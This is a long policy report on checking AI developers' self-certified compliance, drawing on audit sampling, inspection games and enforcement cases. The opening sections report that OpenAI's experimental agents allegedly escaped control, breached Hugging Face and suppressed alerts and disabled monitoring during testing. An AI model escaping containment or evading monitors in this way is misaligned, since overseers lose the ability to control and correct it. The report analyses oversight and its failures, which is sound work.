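On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two older laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the civil code's provision on public nuisance. Its caption and opening statement of the case don't mention SB 53. SB 53 may still be relevant, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and SB 53 expressly leaves the remedies in other laws intact.

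Much of the case nonetheless concerns whether a developer does what it says it does, which is the subject of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI did not comply with its internal policies. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

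The older laws have a practical advantage over SB 53, which lets the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation but not an order that changes how a company works. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge in this suit to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

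The investigation before the suit is some evidence of how well the state can verify a developer's claims when it tries. The California Attorney General's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta has an interest in describing these answers unfavourably, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. But the state did learn about many incidents that the public didn't know of. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

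If that account is fair, a subpoena is a poor substitute for inspection. It comes after the harm, and the company's lawyers decide what to hand over first. An inspector with a standing right of access could have asked for the full list of incidents in June.

### What scored reviews measure

A few researchers have tried to grade companies on whether they keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric, based on eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

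A zero on this rubric may mean either that a company protects its weights badly or that it protects them well but discloses nothing about it. The scores also predate SB 53, which now requires large developers to describe their weight security in their frameworks, so the same rubric would probably give higher scores today even if no company had changed its security.

The high scores need similar caution. OpenAI led the ranking about a year before its models broke into another company, and it is now defending itself against the claim that its public assurances were misleading. The review was right that OpenAI had disclosed more than its competitors. But disclosure is the part of a commitment that a company can most easily show to outsiders, and no document shows how well its monitoring works day to day.

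### How each alleged gap came to light

A watchdog found the alleged gap in the GPT-5.3-Codex release by comparing two documents OpenAI had published. The publication rules helped, because without a binding framework the watchdog would have had no legal claim. However, this method only finds contradictions between published documents, and it works best against companies that make specific commitments and publish a lot.

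Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, noticed the intrusion and told OpenAI, which then disclosed it to the public. None of this required SB 53's reporting channel. Outside researchers examined the breach only afterwards and, as Goyal and colleagues note, on terms agreed with OpenAI. The breach prompted a state investigation that revealed the total of more than 80 losses of control, so that disclosure also depended on Hugging Face noticing the intrusion.

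In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which Boone notes is now part of the state's case. This is the most encouraging example for self-certification because the company volunteered damaging information, although it did so while under investigation and under scrutiny from the whole industry.

No auditor was the first to expose any of these gaps. This is weak evidence about how good auditors are, because none had a legal mandate to look. SB 53's confidential channels may also have caught problems the public hasn't heard about. The first anonymised summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027, and they should give some idea of how much companies and their staff have told the state. They will not reveal that a company quietly skipped a test if the omission harmed nobody outside the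 company and no employee reported it.

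## How often is self-certification wrong when someone checks?

Self-certification is often wrong when someone checks it. Published failure rates range from about a quarter to more than four-fifths, but they measure different things. There are no AI Act declarations to check yet, so the evidence comes from an American energy label, European product tests, a New York City law on hiring software and the cybersecurity of US defence contractors.

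### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a voluntary US government label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 more than 2,400 manufacturers had over 40,000 models in the programme. For most product types, a manufacturer reported its own energy figures on a form, and nobody tested the product before it got the label. The label was valuable to manufacturers because federal agencies had to buy efficient products and a rebate scheme of nearly $300 million was about to subsidise labelled appliances.

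*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Investigators set up four fake companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, because the energy figures passed an automated check and probably nobody read the description. An official asked one company to confirm a dehumidifier's suspiciously good efficiency figure, and accepted the investigators' emailed reply that it was right.

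GAO invented all 20 claims, so the 15 that got through show how easily a false claim could pass, not how often real manufacturers' claims are wrong. GAO did not test any real products, and the evidence on those was patchy. Complaints from competitors had led to a dispute over how LG tested some of its refrigerators, and Haier found that four of its freezer models might use more energy than it had reported because of a defective part. Haier's case looks like an honest mistake, and requiring a signed form does not prevent honest mistakes.

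Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an independent third party, and both rejections came from that group. One was a ventilating fan that the investigators claimed the designated testing institute had approved. Officials asked the institute, which had never seen the fan. The other was a light bulb without results from an accredited laboratory. A third product, a room air cleaner, was approved. The form required a file number from a safety laboratory to show that the cleaner met a standard on ozone emissions, and the investigators left it blank. When officials queried this, the investigators said by email that the product met the standard, and nobody contacted the laboratory. This false approval could have hurt somebody, while most of the others would have cost buyers and taxpayers money.

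Officials replied that tests of products already on sale, scrutiny from competitors and the criminal penalty for false statements kept manufacturers honest. The warning about that penalty cited the wrong title of the US Code. GAO did not examine the tests of products on sale, which limits its findings, but government inspectors had already reported that neither agency running the label had a robust programme for such tests.

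The Environmental Protection Agency, one of those two agencies, had published a plan for outside testing in December 2009, while the investigation was still under way, so the covert test can't be the only reason for the changes that followed. Since 2011, Energy Star has required manufacturers to have every model certified before sale by an independent body, based on tests in a laboratory the agency recognises. The certification bodies must also carry out a sampling audit after models go on sale, retesting about a tenth of them each year.

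### European tests of CE-marked goods

Market surveillance authorities from several countries regularly join EU-funded campaigns in which they buy products already on sale and have laboratories test them. These products carry the same CE mark that high-risk AI systems will carry.

Cheap electronics are the nearest match to the AI Act's internal control, because under EU rules on hazardous substances the maker alone declares that a product complies. Authorities from 13 countries bought 173 products at an average price of €10. According to Mediaconnect's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances*, 37 of the 104 bought in physical shops failed (36%), as did 49 of the 69 bought online (71%). The most common fault was plasticiser in soft cables and plugs, which is unlikely to injure the owner straight away. These figures cover faults in the products themselves, since the authorities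 checked documents and markings separately.

For gas appliances, the European Commission reported in June 2026 that 73% of 74 barbecues, stoves and camping cookers had failed. Twenty-three failed because of missing documents or markings. Another 31 had performance problems, most often with safety at high temperature. (The Commission's notice attributes most of the failures to paperwork, but its own counts point the other way.)

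Gas appliances are not really self-certified, though, because a notified body has to examine the type before the maker can sell it. The same is true of safety shoes, yet 82% of 83 shoe models failed on performance, documents or both, according to The Brussels Times' *Safety shoes failing EU rules spark recalls, bans, and fines* (2026). Some lacked a declaration of conformity or clear instructions, while others gave too little protection against impacts and punctures. The shoes on sale may differ from the example that the manufacturer submitted to the notified body, and some sellers may never have gone to one. Requiring a third-party certificate therefore does not guarantee that the product on the shelf is safe.

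A high failure rate can also consist mostly of less serious faults. In a campaign on radio-controlled toys, which the European Commission also reported in June 2026, laboratory results raised the number of toys that failed from 61 to 71. The Commission gives these as 63% and 81%, which cannot both be shares of the same total, so the counts are safer to use. Authorities have banned the sale of 22 of the toys and asked for changes to seven. The number of bans is probably a better guide than the 81% to how many toys had serious faults.

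### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most relevant case because it regulates AI. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to get the tools independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tools.

A third party carries out the bias audit, but employers in effect self-certify that the law doesn't apply to them, usually without saying so. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Two employers can therefore use the same software but only one of them needs an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

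*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each. Their searches and a follow-up by email found 18 audit reports, from about 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants. The employers were a random sample from a list of 511, but the list consisted largely of firms that recruit from Cornell University, so the result cannot be generalized to all New York employers. The researchers had also added employers already known to have published an audit, which if anything raised the 5% figure.

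The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have put the report where nobody could find it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for New York jobs, which also complies with the law. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no report and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

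Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, and a value below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination law. In interviews for a companion study, however, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. Employers have an obvious reason to hide bad results, because a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, but this evidence doesn't prove that they do.

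The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to enforce the law, but its commissioner told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Fourteen months after the law took effect, the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

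In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also called the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had cited the small number of complaints it received, which now looks like very weak evidence of compliance.

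*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, lists faults in the quality of the bias audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and public posting. A badly posted summary is a paperwork failure, but an auditor with a stake in the result or an audit run on the wrong data is more serious because the bias figures may then be worthless. None of the 17 findings establishes that a tool discriminated, and Local Law 144 wouldn't forbid a tool that did, since it sets no minimum impact ratio.

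The 17 violations are also only potential, and one company may account for several, so 17 in 32 is not a failure rate. All 32 companies had published an audit, and the sampling frame excluded employers that wrongly decided they were exempt.

Even a correct audit can miss discrimination. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to merge data across positions and employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 60 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the merged data show 90 men and 90 women selected, a ratio of 1.0.

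The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Employers that publish nothing are therefore about as safe from enforcement as before. The agency has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut has passed a law that borrows from New York's framework but relies on notices instead of a bias audit. The law takes effect in October 2027.

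### Defence contractors' security scores

US defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements. For years they did little more than accept a contract clause. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the contractors it examined were not consistently meeting the requirements, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. Since late 2020 contractors have had to score themselves from −203 to 110 and enter the result in a government database.

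A contractor's own score can be much higher than an outsider's. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a company in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired scored it at −142. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, according to the Justice Department. MORSECORP admitted to paperwork failures, such as the lack of a consolidated written security plan. It also admitted to missing controls, a failure that could have let an intruder into its network or let defence information out. Because the case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit, it doesn't show how many contractors inflate their scores.

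The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. In the first year, most contractors could still assess themselves. The rule set 10 November 2026 as the start of the second phase, when many contracts involving sensitive information require a certificate from an accredited outside assessor. The contractor chooses and pays the assessor, the certificate lasts three years, and a senior company official must affirm compliance every year in between. Contractors that handle only basic information still assess themselves. Where a tier requires outside certification, the requirement applies to every company in it rather than a sample.

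### Why the rates cannot be averaged

In two 2021 toy-testing campaigns under the same EU programme, the failure rate depended heavily on where inspectors bought the toys. In the first, 25% of electric toys failed laboratory tests (European Commission's *Electric toys*). The second covered 92 toys from web shops and sellers outside the EU, which the authorities had prioritised for a targeted investigation (European Commission's *Toys from non-EU webshops*). In that campaign, 88% of the toys for children under three failed, as did 80% of those for older children. The European Commission rated 53 of the samples a serious risk.

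| Products | Who assesses them before sale | Failed on the product itself | Failed on documents, markings or warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap electronics | Supplier | 50% | Counted separately |
| Electric toys, 2021 | Usually the supplier | 25% | 52% |
| Toys from non-EU web shops, 2021 | Usually the supplier | 80% to 88% | All but one sample |
| Gas appliances, 2026 | Notified body examines the type | 42% | 31% |

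The average of the third column would not be the failure rate of any actual market. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 toy models reach Europe through ordinary shops and 1,000 through foreign web sellers, and that 10% of the first group and 80% of the second are faulty. Then 1,800 of the 11,000 models, or 16%, are faulty. An authority that wants dangerous toys off the market and can test 100 models will sensibly buy 90 from the web sellers and 10 from the shops, and it can expect 73 of them to fail.

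The authority could estimate the true rate by weighting each group's result by its share of the market, but only if it sampled at random within each group and knew each group's size. But inspectors generally choose items that look suspicious, with good reason. The European Commission acknowledged in its report on the 2022 campaigns that samples are usually risk-based and that the results "do not provide a statistically solid picture of the European Single Market".

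Counting paperwork faults pushes the rates up further. A product that lacks the maker's postal address can be counted as a failure, just like a cooker that overheats. Documents matter, since an authority cannot recall a product if it cannot find the maker, but a 52% failure rate on warnings and markings does not mean that half the toys are dangerous.

Publicity adds to this, because newspapers are more likely to report a campaign in which nearly everything fails than one in which nearly everything passes. Anyone who collects cases from the press will therefore end up with too many bad ones. Milder results do exist, such as the 75% pass rate for electric toys. In New York, the selection favors good results instead, because employers decide which audits the public sees.

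Measured failure rates can also understate the true rate. A test detects only the faults it is designed to detect, and a manufacturer can design a product to perform well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

Applying these rates to AI would require further assumptions. A laboratory tests a cable against a legal limit on plasticiser, while the maker of a hiring tool largely sets its own limits under the AI Act, so a low failure rate might only mean that the limits were lenient. But many of the worst results come from cheap goods sold online, sometimes by sellers that authorities struggle to trace. A company that sells hiring software to large employers has contracts, a reputation and customers who can find it, so it would probably comply more often than those sellers, though we can only guess how much more often. Finding out would take a random sample of declared AI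 systems, and the cases here are not a substitute for that.

### What a credible check adds

The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a signature is poor evidence of compliance when there is no prospect of a check. At Energy Star, an official who contacted the testing institute stopped a false claim, and officials who accepted an email did not. New York had an authority with a duty to enforce and published audits to read, but its review found one problem where a more careful reader found 17. Appointing a checker evidently isn't enough, and a regulator may not notice what its reviews miss if nobody rechecks them.

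Some evidence suggests that checking improves compliance, at least with simple duties. EU authorities sweep online marketplaces for legally required product-safety information. In 2026, 91% of marketplaces had registered with the EU's safety portal and named a contact for the authorities, up from 53% a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). The sweeps may have helped, though the rules were new and marketplaces might have caught up anyway. Registration is also among the easiest duties to meet, and in the same sweep, 42% of nearly 1,700 product listings still lacked required details.

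Self-certification can make a later check more effective. MORSECORP had put a number in a government database, so when an outsider calculated a very different one, the government had a specific false statement to pursue. A New York employer that publishes nothing has made no statement, and the city would first have to prove that the law covers the employer's tool. The AI Act is better designed than Local Law 144 on this point because its register of claimed exemptions gives an inspector a name and a claim to test.

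## How many systems must be sampled to find violations?

If one AI system in 20 breaks the rules, 59 random audits give a regulator a 95% chance of finding at least one violator. If one in 1,000 does, the regulator needs about 3,000 audits for the same chance. Both figures assume that audits never miss a violation. To find most of the violators rather than just one, a random sample has to cover most of the market.

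### The chance of finding at least one violator

Suppose a regulator draws systems at random from a large market. Let v be the share of systems that break the rules, and s the audit sensitivity. One audit then finds a violation with probability vs, and finds nothing with probability 1 − vs. If the audits are independent, the chance that all n of them find nothing is (1 − vs)^n. The chance of at least one finding is therefore:

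1 − (1 − vs)^n

If a regulator audits 50 of the 1,000 hypothetical hiring tools, 100 of which are violators, with a sensitivity of 80%, the formula gives a chance of more than 98% of catching at least one violator. However, the regulator can expect to catch only four of the 100.

To plan a programme, the regulator chooses the probability it wants and solves for n. For 95%, n is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − vs), rounded up. Plant-health inspectors use the same formula to look for pests in imported goods, and the International Plant Protection Convention's standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) tabulates the results.

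| Share of violators | Audits find every violation | Audits find 80% | Audits find 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

Halving an audit's sensitivity, s, doubles the number of audits needed, because that number depends only on the product of s and the violation rate, v. For finding violations, a shallow audit that detects half as many is worth using if it costs less than half as much.

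### A register of 2,000 systems

In a market of limited size, each audit also shrinks the pool of unchecked systems, so the regulator needs slightly fewer audits. Let N be the number of systems, d the number of violators and b the accepted chance of missing all of them. A violator escapes selection with probability 1 − n/N, so all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives:

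n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

For 2,000 registered systems with 20 violators and a 5% chance of missing them all, n is 2,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/20)), or about 278 audits. The exact answer is 277. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the approximation exceeds the exact sample size by at most three in the cases relevant to nuclear inspectors.

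The number of audits needed depends little on the size of the market. If 1% of systems are violators, a register of 10,000 needs 294 audits, only 17 more than a register of 2,000. A law that requires audits of a fixed percentage of systems therefore gives weaker protection in small markets. At the same 1% violation rate, auditing 2% of systems gives about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one violator in a market of 2,000 systems, and a 98% chance in a market of 20,000.

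But finding one violator leaves the rest on the market. The 278 audits cover 14% of the register, so on average they find fewer than three of the 20 violators. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, the regulator would have to audit 1,995 of the 2,000 systems, even if no audit missed a violation. Staff in Germany's 33 specialist posts could complete about 200 audits a year, so even 278 would take them nearly a year and a half.

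If auditors also wrongly accuse 1% of the compliant suppliers they check, the 278 audits will produce about three false findings alongside the three true ones. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes how vets, whose disease tests are also imperfect, handle this problem. They set a cut-off in advance and conclude that the disease is rarer than a chosen level if the number of positive tests does not exceed it. A cut-off works for judging a whole herd, but a regulator that wants to fine a particular supplier has to recheck the finding against that supplier.

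### Estimating how common violations are

A random sample can also be used to estimate the violation rate. If p is the share of audits that find a violation, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), provided there are enough findings. Dividing both ends by the sensitivity corrects for missed violations, as before.

Four findings in 50 audits are too few for this shortcut. An exact method gives an interval of about 2% to 19%, or 3% to 24% after correcting for a sensitivity of 80%. Between about 30 and 240 of the 1,000 hiring tools could therefore be discriminatory. That is enough to show that the problem exists but not to decide whether it justifies a new law. In a much larger market, 40 findings in 500 audits would narrow the corrected range to between 7% and 13%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many audits.

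The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of sensitivity. If the regulator knows only that sensitivity is between 50% and 90%, an observed violation rate of 8% could mean a true rate of anywhere from 9% to 16%, before allowing for chance. The regulator can reduce that uncertainty with back-checks, but not with more audits.

Sometimes a sample contains no detected violations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the "rule of three" to the similar case of surgeons who have had no bad outcomes. After n cases without a bad outcome, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, if n is above 30. So 60 clean audits are compatible with a violation rate of up to 5%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%. If the audits catch only half of all violations, those limits double.

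The limit is deliberately pessimistic, and combining several such limits compounds the pessimism, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Comparing limits can also mislead. Suppose a regulator finds no violations in 50 audits of credit-scoring systems and none in 300 audits of hiring tools. The limits are 6% and 1%, but they differ only because the regulator audited fewer credit-scoring systems, which doesn't show that credit scoring is six times worse.

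### How nuclear inspectors use the formula

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this kind of sampling to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The process starts when a state declares its nuclear material and the operator of each facility records how much every container holds. Inspectors then measure the contents of a random sample of containers and compare them with the records. The declaration gives inspectors a list to sample from and a specific figure to test. Without that figure, they couldn't tell whether a half-empty container was missing material.

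Next, the inspectors need a value for d, the number of false entries they want to be able to detect. They get it from the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. An IAEA manual (1982) gives the example of a store with 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. To collect 8 kg, a state would have to empty about 21 of them. Inspectors must check 48 containers to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the emptied containers in the sample.

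The detection probability is a policy choice. The IAEA's current glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels, which for the same store would mean checking 4, 12 or 36 containers. The advisory group that proposed numerical detection goals in 1977 called them provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

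A state might instead take a little from many containers. A sample is then more likely to include a falsified container, but the shortfall in each is harder to measure. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks of many containers with precise measurements of a few. In another example from the 1982 manual, a plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. If the state empties 75 containers, 470 quick checks will probably expose it. If quick checks cannot detect a shortfall of less than a fifth, the state could take just under a fifth of the uranium from each of about 375 containers, and inspectors would need 96 precise measurements to catch it.

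An AI regulator could copy this design by reading many suppliers' documentation and running its own tests on a few products. Justifying a value for d would be harder, because EU law has no equivalent of the significant quantity. Somebody would have to decide whether 20 violators in 2,000 is the level worth detecting.

Finding one violation is also more informative in nuclear safeguards than in a market with many suppliers. All the containers belong to one state, so a single false entry casts doubt on its whole declaration, while one supplier's violation is weak evidence about the others. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore more useful for checking one supplier's test records than for policing a whole market.

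### Systems missing from the list

Sampling declared material can show whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. In 1993, the IAEA began a programme to verify completeness as well, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some of the states it inspected. The programme led to a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

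Checking that declarations are complete is still the harder part. For 61 states in 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material, according to Energy Jobline (2025).

The register of 2,000 AI systems has the same weakness. Suppose suppliers fail to register another 500 high-risk systems, 100 of which break the rules. Even if the regulator audited every registered system perfectly and found all 20 that break the rules, it would still miss five-sixths of the non-compliant systems on the market. To find the rest, it would need sources that do not depend on registration, such as procurement records, advertisements and complaints.

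### Rare failures

For the most severe failures, a system's failure rate in use is often what matters. Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 requests for dangerous information and it refuses them all. By the rule of three, it might still comply with up to one such request in 1,000. If users send ten million of these requests a year, the model could give 10,000 dangerous answers. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

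*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer test queries. It estimates the probability, however small, that each query produces the harmful output, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to predict how risk grows with the number of queries. These probabilities provide more information than a count of passes and failures.

The forecast depends on the test queries resembling those that users will send, so the paper suggests drawing them from past use or small trial releases. The forecast will miss failures that occur only in circumstances the queries never create, such as when the system has access to a tool that the tester did not connect. The paper also describes deliberately searching for inputs that cause failures. This may find a dangerous fault much faster than random testing, but the number of faults found does not show how often they would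 occur in ordinary use.

### Versions that change after the audit

An audit covers only the version the auditor examined. Suppose the regulator spreads its 278 audits evenly over a year, and every supplier substantially changes its product every four months. By the end of the year, all the audits from the first eight months are out of date, as are about half of those from the last four. Only about 46 describe a version still on sale. If all 278 audits found no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate would be about 1% for the versions audited but 6% or 7% for the current ones.

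This is the worst case, because many changes do not affect compliance, and the old results remain useful if the regulator can tell which changes matter. Nuclear inspectors put tamper-indicating seals on containers so that they do not have to measure everything again. A software regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the audited version to detect later changes, but not to determine whether they were important.

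Nuclear inspectors also set deadlines for detection. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Auditors who sample fast-changing AI products yearly would need a similar rule about how soon to check them again.

### Products that share a model

Simple random sampling handles part of the problem of hiring tools that share a model and its faults. If the regulator draws 278 names at random from the register, the chance of drawing at least one of the 20 violators is the same whether or not those 20 share a model.

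The sums change if the regulator saves effort by auditing several tools on each model. Vets face this when they test many animals from the same herd. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the standard correction, the "design effect":

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number sampled from each group, and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different groups) to 1 (identical). Suppose the regulator picks 15 models and audits 20 tools built on each. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 300 audits give about as much information as 62 independent ones. If none of the 300 finds a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate would be about 5%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent audits would give. The 0.2 is only illustrative, and a regulator would have to estimate ρ from its own early audits.

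A lottery can also miss a shared fault if all the auditors use the same test. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 tools inherit the same fault. A sample of 278 would include about 14 of them. If each audit has an independent 50% chance of detecting the fault, the chance that all 14 miss it is about one in 16,000. But if there is a 50% chance that the standard test cannot detect this kind of fault, the chance that all 14 miss it is at least 50%. In that case, using different test methods would help more than auditing more tools.

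Shared models also help regulators. Once an auditor traces a fault in one hiring tool to the underlying model, the regulator has good reason to check every other tool that uses that model, and fixing the model may fix many of them. One audit can then lead the regulator to 100 violators, far more than the sampling formulas would predict. But the regulator has to know which tools run on which model, and entries in the EU database may not name the model.

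## Does the chance of an audit keep suppliers honest?

The chance of an audit keeps a supplier honest if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. In practice, the effect is often modest. In field studies from Indonesia, Brazil and the United States, audits and inspections reduced missing money, corruption or injuries by 3% to 30%.

### The deterrence condition

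Suppose a supplier would gain g by violating a rule. The regulator audits it with probability a, the audit sensitivity is s, and the penalty is F. A violator then pays F with probability a × s, so violating does not pay if:

a·s·F ≥ g

Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping a set of safety tests, and an audit has a 60% chance of exposing this. If the penalty is a single payment of $1 million, the developer loses only $600,000 on average even when an audit is certain, so no audit rate can deter it. If the regulator also makes the developer run the missing tests whenever it finds the violation, the average loss rises to $1.8 million, which is still less than the $2 million saved.

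Suppose the penalty is $1 million a day and the violation lasts 30 days. F is then $30 million, and an audit probability of 2 / (0.6 × 30), or about 11%, is enough.

| Penalty | Average loss to a violator if an audit is certain | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.6 million | None is high enough |
| $5 million | $3 million | 67% |
| $10 million | $6 million | 33% |
| $30 million | $18 million | 11% |
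| $100 million | $60 million | 3% |

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so its deterrent effect depends heavily on whether a court would count 30 days of non-compliance as one violation or 30.

A law that requires a yearly third-party audit of every developer sets a to 100% but does not change s or F. In this example, auditing every developer with a $1 million penalty deters less than auditing one in nine with a $30 million penalty.

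Fines look like a weaker deterrent for small suppliers. Under the EU AI Act, the 40-person maker of a hiring tool faces a maximum fine of €240,000. If the regulator audits one system in 25 each year, again with a sensitivity of 60%, the expected fine is at most €5,760 a year. A serious bias test could easily cost more. However, F should include everything a violator loses, and an order to withdraw its only product might hurt this company far more than the fine.

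### Why higher penalties can mean fewer inspections

The deterrence condition treats the audit rate as fixed, but a regulator may adjust its audits to how suppliers behave. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

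Neither always auditing nor never auditing is stable when there are many developers like the one with $2 million to save and a $30 million penalty. In this example, an audit costs the regulator $60,000, and finding a violation is worth $1 million to it because of the harm this prevents. If the regulator never audits, every developer violates, which makes auditing worthwhile. If it audits everyone, every developer complies, the audits find nothing, and the regulator could save money by stopping.

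The stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The regulator audits just often enough to make developers indifferent between complying and violating, so the audit rate is g/(sF), or 11%. Developers violate at the rate that makes an audit break even for the regulator. If an audit costs k and finding a violation is worth h, that rate is k/(sh) = 60,000 / (0.6 × 1,000,000) = 10%.

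If the legislature doubles the penalty to $60 million, the audit rate falls to under 6% but the violation rate stays at 10%, because the penalty does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. Cheaper or more sensitive audits reduce violations. If the cost of an audit falls to $30,000, for example, the violation rate falls to 5%.

This odd result holds only if the regulator gains nothing from the fine itself. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a public transport company that keeps the fines it collects from passengers without tickets. The inspection rate is then the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who dodge the fare is the cost of a check divided by the fine. With an illustrative fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, the company checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% of them dodge the fare. Doubling the fine halves both percentages,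 because checks can then pay for themselves when fewer people cheat.

In this model, fines exactly cover the cost of inspectors. In Munich in 1997, according to the city treasurer, fines covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before anyone was checked. An AI supplier that can anticipate an audit has a similar advantage.

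Despite the game's result, a higher penalty does deter suppliers when the agency has a fixed budget, because the agency will carry out its audits whether or not each one is worth the money. Over several years, however, the game seems a fair description of budget politics, since a programme that rarely finds anything is easy to cut.

### Promising an audit rate in advance

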